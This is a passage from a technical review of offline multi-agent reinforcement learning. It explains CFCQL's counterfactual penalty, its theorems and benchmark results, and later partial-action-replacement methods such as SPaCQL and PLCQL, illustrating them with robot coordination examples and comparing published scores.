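with aᵢ drawn from μᵢ and a₋ᵢ from the log. The weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. In a table, the update becomes

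Q(s, a) = y − α · ( Σᵢ λᵢ μᵢ/βᵢ − 1 ).

The ratios are now averaged instead of multiplied. When all five robots pick their 5% actions, the value falls by 9.5, the same amount as for one robot.

"Counterfactual" here means only that the penalty changes one agent's action and keeps the others' logged actions. Shao and colleagues took the word from methods that use a similar substitution to assign credit to each agent, but CFCQL's penalty assigns no credit. *MASTARS* (2026), which uses CFCQL to compare original datasets with artificially extended ones, mistakenly describes the penalty as fixing the agent's own action and averaging over the others' actions. The formula beside that description gives the roles correctly but omits the weights λᵢ.

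To compare the two penalties for a whole policy π, let dᵢ measure how far agent i departs from its own logged behaviour in state s:

dᵢ(s) = Σ πᵢ(aᵢ|s) · ( πᵢ(aᵢ|s)/βᵢ(aᵢ|s) − 1 ), summed over agent i's actions.

Averaging the two table penalties over the policy's actions, with μ = π, gives one divergence for each method:

D_MA(s) = Σ π(a|s) · ( π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 ) = (1 + d₁)(1 + d₂) … (1 + dₙ) − 1

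D_CF(s) = Σ π(a|s) · ( Σᵢ λᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ|s)/βᵢ(aᵢ|s) − 1 ) = λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λₙdₙ

If each agent always picks an action that the behaviour policy took half the time, every dᵢ is 1. MACQL's divergence is then 2⁵ − 1 = 31 for five agents and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 for ten, while CFCQL's is 1 in both cases.

| How often the old team took each agent's chosen action | MACQL, 5 agents | MACQL, 10 agents | CFCQL, any number |
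|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.69 | 1.87 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 31 | 1,023 | 1 |
| 5% | 3.2 million | 10 trillion | 19 |

A smaller α would shrink MACQL's penalty by the same factor everywhere. When the probability of each agent's action in the log falls from 90% to 50%, CFCQL's divergence grows by a factor of 9 for a team of any size, while MACQL's grows by a factor of 45 with five agents and 548 with ten. An α small enough to permit moderately unusual joint actions would therefore leave MACQL with almost no penalty on slight departures from the log.

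The largest figures overstate what happens in practice because they apply to a table with a fixed μ. Implementations use the smooth maximum log Σ exp Q, which penalises an action less as its value falls. MACQL still has to take this maximum over every joint action, or 243 terms for the five robots, and Shao and colleagues approximated it from a sample. CFCQL needs only three terms per robot, or 15 in all.

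### Which joint actions the penalty reaches

CFCQL's penalty directly applies only to joint actions that differ from a logged one in a single agent's action. This is enough for the doorway example, where the log contains only cases in which one robot goes and the other waits. If the second robot goes and the first waits, changing the first robot's action to going produces a collision, so the penalty lowers the collision's value even though the log contains no collisions. OMAC had no such penalty and could value the collision at 10.

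The joint action that caused trouble in the aisle was all five robots reversing. If the log contains only single-file movement, this differs from every logged joint action in all five robots' actions, so CFCQL's penalty never evaluates it. The penalty can lower its value only by generalisation from the joint actions it does evaluate. QMIX makes this likely, because lowering each robot's individual value for "reverse" cannot raise the team value of all five reversing. A critic that takes the whole joint action as a single input does not have this constraint.

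This difficulty does not appear in the table formula, because its assumptions give every combination some probability in the log. The loss itself does not require the behaviour policy to factorise. When the old agents coordinated, the ratio for agent i compares μᵢ with how often the agent took that action *given what its teammates did*. In the doorway log, each robot goes half the time, but never while the other is going. Sampling teammates' actions from the same log entry accounts for this.

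### What the theorems guarantee

Shao and colleagues prove four results about CFCQL. Theorem 4.1 carries CQL's central guarantee over to the team. Let V(s) be the policy's true value and V̂(s) the value under CFCQL's critic. With high probability, for every logged state,

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · [(I − γP)⁻¹ D_CF](s) + sampling error.

P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and the factor (I − γP)⁻¹ adds up the divergence over all future states, discounted by γ. If D_CF is 1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, the penalty lowers the estimated value by 10α. The penalty never raises the estimated value, because dᵢ also equals Σ (πᵢ − βᵢ)²/βᵢ, which is zero when agent i copies the behaviour policy exactly and positive otherwise.

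To rule out overestimation, α must be large enough for the penalty to exceed the sampling error. The threshold is proportional to 1/D_CF(s), so a weaker penalty needs a larger α to give the same protection. The threshold also grows without limit as the policy approaches the behaviour policy. With no sampling error, any positive α would be enough.

The second theorem (4.2) compares the two divergences. D_CF is never larger than D_MA, and

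D_MA(s)/D_CF(s) ≥ exp( Σ KL(πᵢ‖βᵢ) ),

where the sum leaves out the agent whose policy is furthest from the data. In the example with 50% actions, each KL divergence is ln 2, so for five agents the theorem guarantees a ratio of at least 2⁴ = 16. The actual ratio is 31. The lower bound grows exponentially with the team only if the additional agents also depart from their logged behaviour.

How much return the penalty may cost is the subject of Theorem 4.3. It requires full coverage: in every state, the behaviour policy must give every action of every agent a probability of at least ε. If J is the true expected return and π* the best policy, then with high probability

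J(π_MA) ≥ J(π*) − α/(1 − γ) · (1/εⁿ − 1) − sampling error

J(π_CF) ≥ J(π*) − α/(1 − γ) · (1/ε − 1) − sampling error.

With ε = 0.05 and five agents, the worst-case values are about 3.2 million for MACQL (1/εⁿ − 1) and 19 for CFCQL (1/ε − 1). Even CFCQL's bound can be too loose to be useful. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, every return lies between −10 and 10, so no policy can fall more than 20 short of the best. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is therefore useful only if α is below about 0.1 for CFCQL and about 0.0000006 for MACQL.

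The logs most likely to cause over-optimisation also lack full coverage. If the old controller never reversed a robot in some state, ε is zero and both gaps are infinite. Random data satisfy the coverage assumption much better than expert data do.

Theorem 4.4 concerns *safe policy improvement*, which means a limit ζ on how far the new policy can fall below the old team's return: J(π) ≥ J(β) − ζ. CFCQL has the better guarantee, ζ_CF ≤ ζ_MA, once the number of agents reaches

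n ≥ log_{1/ε} ( 1/ε + (2K/α) · (1/√ε − 1) ).

K combines the statistical uncertainty about rewards and transitions, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The required team size grows only logarithmically with K, so it stays small even when K is large. With ε = 0.05, two agents suffice if 2K/α is 100, and four suffice if it is 10,000.

The claim that CFCQL's guarantee does not depend on the number of agents is sound for the penalty but doubtful for the sampling error. The proof obtains ζ_CF by analogy with ζ_MA, replacing D_MA with D_CF in the sampling term of MACQL's formula. But that term measures how accurately the new policy's return can be estimated from the log, which depends on how often the log contains the policy's joint actions. The choice of penalty does not affect that frequency, so all five robots reverse together in about one of every 3.2 million logged visits under either method.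 Without further assumptions about how the agents' effects combine, a larger team still needs far more data.

### Weighting the agents

Averaging can make the penalty too weak when only one agent departs from the data. Suppose one of five robots always picks an action that the behaviour policy takes 5% of the time, while the other four follow the behaviour policy exactly. MACQL's divergence is 19. CFCQL's, with equal weights of one fifth, is 3.8, and in a team of ten it would be 1.9. The penalty for one robot's departure shrinks as the team grows, even though a single robot can cause a pile-up.

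One alternative is to put all the weight on the agent that departs most from its logged behaviour. Shao and colleagues chose a compromise:

λᵢ(s) = exp(τ · rᵢ(s)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · rⱼ(s)),

where rᵢ is the average of πᵢ/βᵢ over the actions of agent i's policy. At τ = 0 all agents have the same weight, and as τ grows the weight moves to the agent with the largest departure. (Shao and colleagues call τ a temperature, but it works in the opposite direction to ICQ's T, since a higher τ makes the weights less equal.)

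The ratios rᵢ were large and unstable, so the implementation uses the KL divergence between πᵢ and βᵢ instead. For the misbehaving robot, this is ln 20, about 3.0. At τ = 1, the robot gets 83% of the weight, and CFCQL's divergence rises from 3.8 to 15.8. The paper's appendix has a minus sign before τ in this version, which would cut the robot's weight to about 1%. This is presumably a misprint, since it contradicts the stated purpose.

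Unequal weights require estimating βᵢ, a step that ICQ and OMIGA were designed to avoid. For discrete actions, CFCQL trains a behaviour-cloning network on the log. For continuous actions, it estimates the density of logged actions with a variational autoencoder, a generative network that learns to reproduce its training data. Setting τ = 0 makes the weights equal, so neither network is needed.

On the StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z, the best τ was usually above zero but finite, and performance did not depend strongly on it. The choice of α mattered more. In the particle task World, α affected performance more on the narrow expert and medium datasets than on the random and medium-replay ones, so a poor choice does the most harm when the data are narrow.

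### Updating the policies

With discrete actions, QMIX's individual values already determine each agent's choice. With continuous actions, CFCQL trains a central critic and one actor per agent, as in MADDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for teams. One way to update the actors is jointly: all agents' actions come from their current policies, and each actor shifts to raise the critic's value of that combination. CFCQL instead follows the gradient of

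E Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), with aᵢ from πᵢ and a₋ᵢ from the log.

CFCQL's penalty lowers the values of joint actions where one agent deviates from the data, but the critic gets no direct training on joint actions where all agents follow their new policies. Those values may still be far too high, and an actor trained to maximise them would over-optimise. Using the teammates' logged actions to train the actor keeps it within the region the penalty covers, but each agent then learns to suit its teammates' old behaviour instead of their new policies.

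One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of entries (s, a, r, s′) from the log.
2. Compute Q(s, a) with QMIX for discrete actions, or with the central critic for continuous ones.
3. Compute the weight λᵢ of each agent.
4. For each agent, hold the teammates' logged actions fixed and take log Σ exp Q over the agent's own actions. Add up the results with the weights λᵢ and subtract Q(s, a) to get the penalty.
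5. Compute the Bellman target with a slowly updated copy of the critic, and adjust the critic to reduce α times the penalty plus the squared error.
6. For continuous actions, move each agent's policy one step along its own gradient.
7. At fixed intervals, copy the critic's current weights into the slowly updated version.

Step 5 contains no counterfactual substitution. The target still uses every agent's maximising or newly learned action in s′, so it can include joint actions in which several agents' actions differ from the log at once.

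### Results by dataset

Shao and colleagues built a task called Equal Line to test how the two penalties scale. The agents start close together at one end of a line and must spread out evenly. Each can stay or move by one of five distances in either direction, and the shared reward depends on changes in the smallest gap between agents. The dataset for each team size held 1,000 trajectories from fully trained QMIX agents. As the number of agents grew, MACQL's return relative to the behaviour policy dropped sharply, while CFCQL's stayed roughly constant. CFCQL scaled well even though the full-coverage assumption is unlikely to hold here, since trained agents probably use few of the 11 moves in any one state.

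The continuous-control experiments used datasets from OMAR, a method that combines independent CQL for each agent with a search for better actions. The table averages the normalised scores across three particle tasks: Cooperative Navigation, Predator-prey and World (a larger chase with food and hiding places). It lists the normalised scores for multi-agent HalfCheetah separately.

| Data | Particle tasks: CFCQL | OMAR | MACQL | HalfCheetah: CFCQL | OMAR | MACQL |
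|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.6 | 17.1 | 27.5 | 39.7 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Medium-replay | 65.6 | 42.6 | 16.9 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Medium | 75.8 | 63.1 | 45.6 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 51.5 |
| Expert | 116.6 | 113.8 | 73.4 | 118.5 | 113.5 | 50.1 |

CFCQL had the highest score on 11 of the 12 particle datasets. The exception was expert data for Cooperative Navigation, where OMAR scored 114.9 and CFCQL 112. All these runs used equal agent weights. CFCQL's lead was largest on random data, and in Cooperative Navigation and Predator-prey it scored higher on random data than on medium-replay. Random logs contain many different actions, so the full-coverage assumption is closer to true for them. Some of the other leads were negligible, such as on medium data for Predator-prey, where CFCQL scored 68.5 and OMAR 66.7, with standard deviations above 20 over five runs.

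On HalfCheetah, CFCQL again led by a wide margin only on the random dataset, scoring 39.7 against OMAR's 13.5. IQL, an in-sample method that imitates logged actions and gives more weight to the better ones, scored within three points of CFCQL on the other three datasets. It was slightly ahead on medium data, with 81.3.

Much of CFCQL's success on HalfCheetah came from the policy update. When Shao and colleagues kept the penalty but switched to the joint update, the score fell from 39.7 to 23.9 on random data, from 80.5 to 43.8 on medium and from 118.5 to 3.7 on expert. With the joint update, CFCQL still scored higher than MACQL on random and medium-replay data but lower on medium and expert data. These results fit the reasoning behind CFCQL's own update, since the critic can learn little from a narrow log about joint actions in which every agent deviates. A further variant that also used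 one agent's new action at a time in the Bellman target raised the random score to 48.7 but brought no gain on the other datasets.

In StarCraft, Shao and colleagues used QMIX to produce 16 datasets on four maps. CFCQL had the highest or joint-highest win rate on 13 of them. Its clearest leads were on medium and mixed data. CFCQL won 40% of battles on medium data for 2s3z, where no other method exceeded 19%, and 60% on mixed data for 3s_vs_5z, where behaviour cloning was second with 21%.

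Behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the logged actions, often did nearly as well as CFCQL. On 5m_vs_6m, in which five Marines fight six, CFCQL won 29% of battles on medium data and behaviour cloning won 28%. On expert data, they won 84% and 82%. AWAC, which imitates the better logged actions more strongly, led on two datasets. It won 78% against CFCQL's 76% on mixed data for 5m_vs_6m, and 43% against 41% on medium data for 6h_vs_8z, where behaviour cloning won 40%. On expert data for 3s_vs_5z, CFCQL, IQL and AWAC all won 99%. ICQ led on the remaining dataset, mixed data for 2s3z, by 85% to 84%.

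MACQL's results agree only partly with the theory. On expert data, it won 92% of battles with three agents in 3s_vs_5z and none with six in 6h_vs_8z, as expected if the penalty multiplies across agents. But it won 58% in 2s3z and 1% in 5m_vs_6m, even though both maps have five agents. Shao and colleagues attribute the variation to map difficulty as well as team size.

They also varied the amount of data on 6h_vs_8z. They drew smaller datasets of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 trajectories from the full datasets of 50,000, and trained CFCQL on each size until it stopped improving. A conservative penalty limits the damage from missing data, but CFCQL still reached better final win rates with larger datasets.

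### Limitations and later comparisons

Shao and colleagues state two limitations of CFCQL. With continuous actions, it may learn more slowly than methods that train agents independently, because each log entry improves one agent's policy at a time. With discrete actions, it inherits QMIX's inability to represent tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does.

In the doorway example, this limitation can undo the penalty. Suppose the critic is a plain sum that correctly gives both successful combinations a value of 5. The values of the two missing combinations, both going (a collision) and both waiting (a stand-off), must then add up to 10, so lowering one raises the other. Because the penalty applies equally to both, they settle at 5 each. That is better than the 10 OMAC could reach, but the robots still have no reason to prefer the combinations that work.

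CFCQL has had mixed results as a baseline in papers from 2025 and 2026. In *B3C*, Kim and Sycara (2025) took TD3+BC, an actor-critic method with a behaviour-cloning term, and retuned the balance between its two terms for each task. This raised its score on random data for Cooperative Navigation from 9.8 to 72.6, above CFCQL's 62.2. The retuned method beat CFCQL's published scores on nine of the 12 particle datasets. Their own method, which also caps the target value at the highest return in the dataset, beat CFCQL's scores on ten. Tuning on the task gives a method an advantage it would not have with only logged data, but CFCQL's original lead over TD3+BC was evidently due to both TD3+BC's settings and the counterfactual penalty.

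Kim and Sycara also compared the methods on 30 multi-agent MuJoCo datasets. CFCQL did well on the four fully observable HalfCheetah datasets. With expert data, its return was 4,999, compared with 3,384 for OMIGA and an average of 2,785 in the data. It did poorly on expert data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, where its return was 719 and the data averaged 2,452. On 19 of the 30 datasets, CFCQL's return was below the average in the data, so faithfully copying the recorded behaviour would probably have done better. HalfCheetah, the only MuJoCo task in CFCQL's original experiments, is unusually favourable to it.

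Some later papers, including *CoFlow* (2026) and *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025), use MACQL as a baseline but omit CFCQL. MACQL sometimes performs better than the theory implies. In the 2025 paper, it averaged 2,368 over 12 MuJoCo datasets with teams of two to six agents, while OMIGA averaged 1,856. CFCQL's results in *B3C* average 2,147 on what appear to be the same datasets, since OMIGA's average there is identical. Different groups probably tuned the two methods differently, so these results do not establish that MACQL is better, but they suggest that for small teams the choice of settings can matter as much as whether the penalty multiplies or averages.

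*Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) reports returns on medium-replay data for the StarCraft map 2s3z. CFCQL earned 16.79 and behaviour cloning 16.71, a difference smaller than CFCQL's standard deviation of 0.27. In the original CFCQL experiments, which used their own medium-replay data for this map, CFCQL won 55% of battles and behaviour cloning won 33%. Returns and win rates are different measures, and the datasets may also differ, but CFCQL's advantage over behaviour cloning clearly does not depend on the map alone.

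*Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (Jin and Montana, 2026) gives the widest recent comparison, setting its method against CFCQL's published scores on 32 particle, HalfCheetah and StarCraft datasets. CFCQL scored higher on seven, five of them expert datasets. It was furthest behind on data from random or partly trained agents. On medium-replay data for Cooperative Navigation, for example, CFCQL scored 52.2 and the newer method 95.4. CFCQL had done especially well on random data in 2023, but newer methods have since scored higher on it.

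The newer method and its predecessor, introduced in *Partial Action Replacement* (Jin and Montana, 2025), both keep CFCQL's penalty but change the Bellman target. In CFCQL's target, every agent switches to its new action at once.

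## Replacing only some agents' actions when estimating future value

CFCQL's Bellman target uses every agent's new action at once, so it can depend on joint actions that the penalty never evaluates directly, such as all five robots reversing. *Partial action replacement*, from Jin and Montana, reduces this dependence by starting from the joint action that the old team took in the next state and replacing only some agents' actions with actions from the new policies.

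### Replacing one agent's action

The simplest version, individual conservative Q-learning with Q-sharing (ICQL-QS), replaces a single action. The target for agent i is

yᵢ = r + γ · Q(s′, a′ᵢ, a′₋ᵢ),

with a′ᵢ from the agent's new policy and the teammates' actions a′₋ᵢ from the log. All agents share one critic. Training averages the squared errors for the n targets and adds a penalty like CFCQL's.

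Suppose the new policies make all five robots reverse. In the earlier log, all five reversed on one visit in 3.2 million, but on about one visit in 30, a particular robot reversed while the other four moved forward. The critic is therefore trained on far more examples of the joint actions in ICQL-QS's targets than of all five robots reversing.

The drawback is that the critic now estimates the return of a team in which, at every future step, one randomly chosen agent follows its new policy and the others behave as before. All the agents follow their new policies after deployment, so the critic no longer estimates the value of the new joint policy.

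Jin and Montana prove that averaging the agents' squared errors gives the critic the same gradient as one squared error against the average target. They argue that the shared critic therefore lets the agents coordinate. But the average target still includes only joint actions in which one agent's action is replaced. If two robots must both move aside to let a third pass, and the old team never did this, no target will include that manoeuvre.

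### Mixing different numbers of replacements

Soft-partial conservative Q-learning (SPaCQL) adds targets with more replacements. For each k from 1 to n, it defines the operator

T⁽ᵏ⁾Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′⁽ᵏ⁾) ],

where a′⁽ᵏ⁾ is the logged next joint action with the actions of k randomly chosen agents replaced. At k = 1 this is the average ICQL-QS target, and at k = n it is the ordinary actor-critic target.

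SPaCQL averages the n operators with weights that depend on an ensemble of ten critics. Let uₖ be the standard deviation of the ten values for a′⁽ᵏ⁾. The weights and the target are

wₖ = (1/uₖ) / Σⱼ (1/uⱼ)

y = r + γ Σₖ wₖ · minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′⁽ᵏ⁾).

The minimum is taken over slowly updated copies of the ten critics, and all ten train towards the same y. The penalty comes from CFCQL. Also as in CFCQL, each actor learns with its teammates' actions set to the logged ones, an approach that *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* calls "Best Response Under Data".

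In this example, three robots advanced in single file in the log, and each robot's new policy is to reverse. The reward is 1 and γ = 0.9. The ensemble values below are invented.

| Robots replaced | Lowest of the ten values | Standard deviation u | 1/u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |

The weighted value is 6.25 + 3.75 + 1.875 = 11.875, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 11.875 ≈ 11.7. The target would have been 28 if all three actions had been replaced, and 10 if only one had. If the true value of all three reversing is −5, the weights have removed most of the error.

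The result depends on the critics making different mistakes. If all ten critics valued the triple reversal at about 30, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its weight would rise to 0.57 and the target to 20.5. The formula gives more weight to replacing fewer actions only when the standard deviation grows with k, the number replaced. Multiplying every standard deviation by ten leaves the weights unchanged, and the formula has no term for k = 0, so the target includes new actions even where the critics differ widely about all of them.

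Jin and Montana also point out that each T⁽ᵏ⁾ is a *γ-contraction*. Applying it to two different tables of Q-values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single set of finite values. A fixed-weight average of contractions is also a contraction, but SPaCQL's weights change with the critics' values, which this argument does not cover. The contraction property also does not rule out over-optimisation, because a neural network cannot change one entry in the table without affecting others. The ordinary Bellman operator is a γ-contraction too, and QMIX's estimates still exploded in the five-agent toy problem.

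### Ensemble disagreement as a guide

Critics that start from different random weights tend to give similar values where data are plentiful and different values where data are scarce, as *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Jin and Montana measured this disagreement in Cooperative Navigation. On random data, ICQL-QS consistently showed less disagreement than CFCQL. On expert data, the two showed similar levels, with ICQL-QS lower by the end of training, but ICQL-QS scored worse, so lower disagreement did not mean a better policy.

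The shared target is another possible weakness. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, studied single-agent methods that subtract the ensemble's standard deviation from its average value. If each critic trains towards its own target, this correction can only lower the final estimate. If all critics share a target that already contains the correction, bootstrapping combines corrections from many state-action pairs. Some of these corrections can have negative coefficients, and the total can then raise an estimate that it should lower. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics, excluded those whose values would diverge, and found 221 in which the total raised the estimate for at least one state-action pair.

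SPaCQL takes the minimum instead of subtracting a standard deviation, so that analysis does not apply directly. But Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested a shared minimum. With four critics, it matched independent targets on standard locomotion tasks, but with 64, its performance dropped sharply on seven of 12 datasets. On harder tasks where a four-legged robot must cross a maze, it failed with both ensemble sizes, while independent targets did well. Jin and Montana do not report a version of SPaCQL with independent targets.

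Narrow datasets cause problems even with independent targets. Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes needed a CQL-style penalty on expert datasets, and suggest that an ensemble cannot accurately predict the value of poor actions when the data contain none. SPaCQL's penalty may therefore be necessary on such data. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that ensembles often fail to distinguish a lack of data from randomness in the environment. An action that appears often in the data but has unpredictable results could then receive too little weight.

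Larger ensembles can help, but they slow training. On one large maze, going from four critics to 64 raised the score of Ghasemipour and colleagues' method from 46.8 to 72.6. Compared with using a single critic, training ran at 64% of the speed with four critics and 11% with 64 critics.

### Linear or exponential growth?

Jin and Montana argue that distribution shift grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of agents whose actions change. They measure shift by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

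Let δᵢ be the largest such distance, over all states, between agent i's new policy and its logged behaviour. If the old agents acted independently in each state and all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the bound on the error in the policy's estimated value is

|V − V̂| ≤ ‖Q^π − Q*‖ + ‖Q* − Q̂‖ + 4γ/(1 − γ)² · Σ δᵢ.

Q^π contains the true values of the new policy, Q* contains those of the best policy, and Q̂ contains the critic's estimates. Each ‖·‖ is the largest absolute difference over all states and joint actions. For SPaCQL, the theorem uses the average δᵢ times the expected number of replaced actions, Σ wₖk, instead of Σ δᵢ. This expected number is 1.44 in the three-robot example.

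The linear growth comes from the choice of distance. For agents that act independently, Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, gives the standard limits

max δᵢ ≤ δ_joint ≤ min(1, Σ δᵢ).

These limits also apply when every agent changes its action at once. The joint distance cannot exceed 1, so it cannot keep growing exponentially under any method. The exponential growth in MACQL's penalty came from density ratios, π(a|s)/β(a|s), which multiply across agents. The table compares the two measures when each replaced agent always picks an action that the old team took half the time.

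| Agents replaced | Joint total variation distance | Sum of the agents' distances | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.5 | 32 |

Replacing five agents' actions instead of three hardly changes the joint distance, but it cuts the share of log entries with the required combination from one in eight to one in 32. The density ratio is therefore the better guide to how much evidence the critic has. Replacing only one of five agents' actions reduces this ratio from 32 to 2. The ratio still grows exponentially, but with the number of agents replaced instead of the size of the team.

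Even the joint total variation distance is not simply the sum of the agents' individual distances. Suppose each of 100 agents has δᵢ = 0.01, so the sum is 1. If 1% of each agent's actions are now ones the old team never took, the joint distance is 0.63. If each agent only shifts its odds between two common actions from 49.5:50.5 to 50.5:49.5, the joint distance is at most 0.1. Kontorovich proved that any upper and lower bounds based only on the individual distances must have a gap that grows with √n. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) likewise concludes that the individual distances only bound the joint one.

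The bound gives little protection against over-optimisation. Its second term, ‖Q* − Q̂‖, is the critic's largest error at any joint action, including those missing from the log. An average error cannot exceed the largest error, so the first two terms already bound |V − V̂|, and the linearly growing term is unnecessary. The proof also assumes that no two of the critic's values differ by more than 2/(1 − γ), or 20 at γ = 0.9, which excludes exploding estimates.

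For logs in which the agents coordinated, Jin and Montana add κ to Σ δᵢ, where κ is the largest total variation distance between the old team's joint behaviour and that of agents acting independently with the same individual action probabilities. In the doorway log, where exactly one robot goes each time, κ is 0.5. At γ = 0.9, this κ adds 180 to the bound, although every true return lies between −10 and 10.

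### Where partial replacement wins and loses

The table shows normalised scores. The last column gives the best result among OMAR, MACQL, IQL, TD3+BC and DoF. DoF uses a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. It has no HalfCheetah results.

| Task | Data | CFCQL | ICQL-QS | SPaCQL | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation | Random | 62.2 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 45.6 |
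| | Medium-replay | 52.2 | 58.2 | 71.9 | 57.4 |
| | Medium | 65.0 | 62.5 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| | Expert | 112.0 | 97.2 | 111.9 | 136.4 |
| Predator-prey | Random | 78.5 | – | 89.4 | 25.2 |
| | Medium-replay | 71.1 | – | 75.0 | 65.4 |
| | Medium | 68.5 | – | 61.9 | 86.3 |
| | Expert | 118.2 | – | 111.2 | 125.6 |
| World | Random | 68.0 | 89.9 | 94.3 | 13.1 |
| | Medium-replay | 73.4 | 82.5 | 105.2 | 58.6 |
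| | Medium | 93.8 | 88.6 | 98.1 | 85.2 |
| | Expert | 119.7 | 106.5 | 112.3 | 135.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 39.7 | – | 43.8 | 13.5 |
| | Medium-replay | 59.5 | – | 66.1 | 58.8 |
| | Medium | 80.5 | – | 70.3 | 81.3 |
| | Expert | 118.5 | – | 110.5 | 115.6 |

SPaCQL had the highest score on 10 of the 16 datasets, including every random and medium-replay dataset but none of the expert ones. ICQL-QS scored higher than CFCQL on random and medium-replay data in both tasks, and lower on medium and expert data.

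In the doorway example, coordinated data remove the advantage. Suppose the first robot goes and the second waits in half of the logged cases, and the reverse happens in the other half. Under the new policies, the first robot always goes and the second always waits. Replacing both actions always gives this combination, which is in the log and earns 5. Replacing only one action gives it half the time. Otherwise, the new action is paired with a logged action from the opposite arrangement, causing either a collision (−10) or a stand-off (0), neither of which is in the log. Even a critic with perfect values would average these cases to (5 − 10 + 5 + 0)/4 = 0, undervaluing a good policy. When agents act independently, as in random data, one agent's new action is much more likely to have appeared alongside its teammates' logged actions.

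Independence does not fully explain the results on medium-replay data. These logs mix many stages of training, so the agents' actions can be correlated across the log even if the agents acted independently at each stage. The logs also contain many different combinations of actions, and this variety may matter as much as independence.

Jin and Montana's first paper has no ablation that removes one component of SPaCQL at a time. On random data for Cooperative Navigation, ICQL-QS already achieved almost all of SPaCQL's gain. On medium-replay data, SPaCQL scored 13.7 points more than ICQL-QS, but the published results do not separate the effect of the weights from that of taking the minimum over ten critics. A plot of the weights shows single replacements receiving the most weight on random and medium-replay data, and larger replacements gaining weight on expert data. The plot rescales the weights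 to a common range, so it does not show how large the differences were.

In 2023, Shao and colleagues had already tested a CFCQL variant that replaces a single agent's action in the target. On HalfCheetah, SPaCQL beat this variant only on medium-replay data, so its more elaborate target had no general advantage over the simpler one on this task.

### Learning how many actions to replace

SPaCQL has to evaluate n joint actions for every target. Jin and Montana's March 2026 follow-up, PLCQL, trains a small network to choose one value of k for each next state, where k is the number of agents whose actions are replaced. PLCQL still picks the agents themselves at random.

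Jin and Montana treat the choice as a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which each choice earns an immediate reward and does not affect later situations. This fits because k changes only the current training target. The network learns by proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. Its reward for choosing k is

(σ(−uT) + 0.5) · Q₁(s′, a′⁽ᵏ⁾),

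where Q₁ is the first critic's value, u is the ensemble's standard deviation, T is a positive constant and σ is the logistic function, which is 0.5 at zero and falls towards 0 as uT grows. The multiplier is therefore 1 when the critics agree exactly and never falls below 0.5. The critics then train towards r + γ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′⁽ᵏ⁾) for the chosen k.

This reward can favour the errors that partial replacement is meant to avoid. In the example with three robots, suppose the first critic's values are the ones in the table. At T = 1, the rewards are 7.7 for one replacement, 7.4 for two and 15 for three. The network would learn to replace all three actions, which gives a target of 28, compared with SPaCQL's 11.7. Halving an overestimate still leaves it too high if it was more than twice the correct value. When values are negative, the multiplier favours uncertain estimates, because an uncertain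 −10 becomes −5 and so ranks above a certain −10.

PLCQL still performed well in the experiments, with the highest score on 21 of 32 datasets from the particle tasks, HalfCheetah and StarCraft. Jin and Montana report that it beat SPaCQL on 27, but their tables show 26 wins, two ties and four losses. On the World task, PLCQL scored 133.0 against SPaCQL's 112.3 with expert data, but 84.9 against 94.3 with random data.

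In StarCraft, results varied widely between runs. On mixed data for 3s_vs_5z, PLCQL won 47% of battles with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points over five runs, so it probably won almost every battle in some runs and almost none in others. CFCQL won 60%, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

The ablation covers one particle dataset and one StarCraft dataset:

| Version | Cooperative Navigation, medium-replay (score) | 2s3z, medium (win rate) |
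|---|---|---|
| Full PLCQL | 95.4 | 51% |
| Without the uncertainty multiplier | 90.6 | 48% |
| Always one replacement | 58.2 | 43% |
| Always replacing every agent | 52.2 | 40% |

Removing the multiplier made little difference compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 6 to 8 points on Cooperative Navigation). Fixing k seems to matter much more. But the last row matches CFCQL's published results on both datasets, and the 58.2 for one replacement matches ICQL-QS's earlier score. If these figures come from the earlier experiments, the comparison also includes the effect of the ten-critic minimum, and the gain from learning k could be much smaller than it appears.

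PLCQL evaluates one replaced joint action per target, whereas SPaCQL evaluates six on a map with six agents. Each evaluation still uses ten critics, and CFCQL's penalty still requires calculations for every agent, so total computation falls by less than a factor of six. Jin and Montana report faster training but give no timings.

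## Assigning credit when some agents in the data act well and others badly

Several of the methods described so far evaluate an agent's new action together with its teammates' logged actions, which may have been bad. Suppose a robot can either help a partner lift a heavy crate or carry a small parcel alone. Carrying the parcel always gives a reward of 0.3. Lifting the crate gives a reward of 1, but only if the partner grips it properly, which the logged partner did 20% of the time. Lifting therefore averaged 0.2 in the data, and a robot that learns only from its own actions and the shared reward will choose the parcel. If training also taught the partner to grip properly, lifting would give a reward of 1 and be the best choice.

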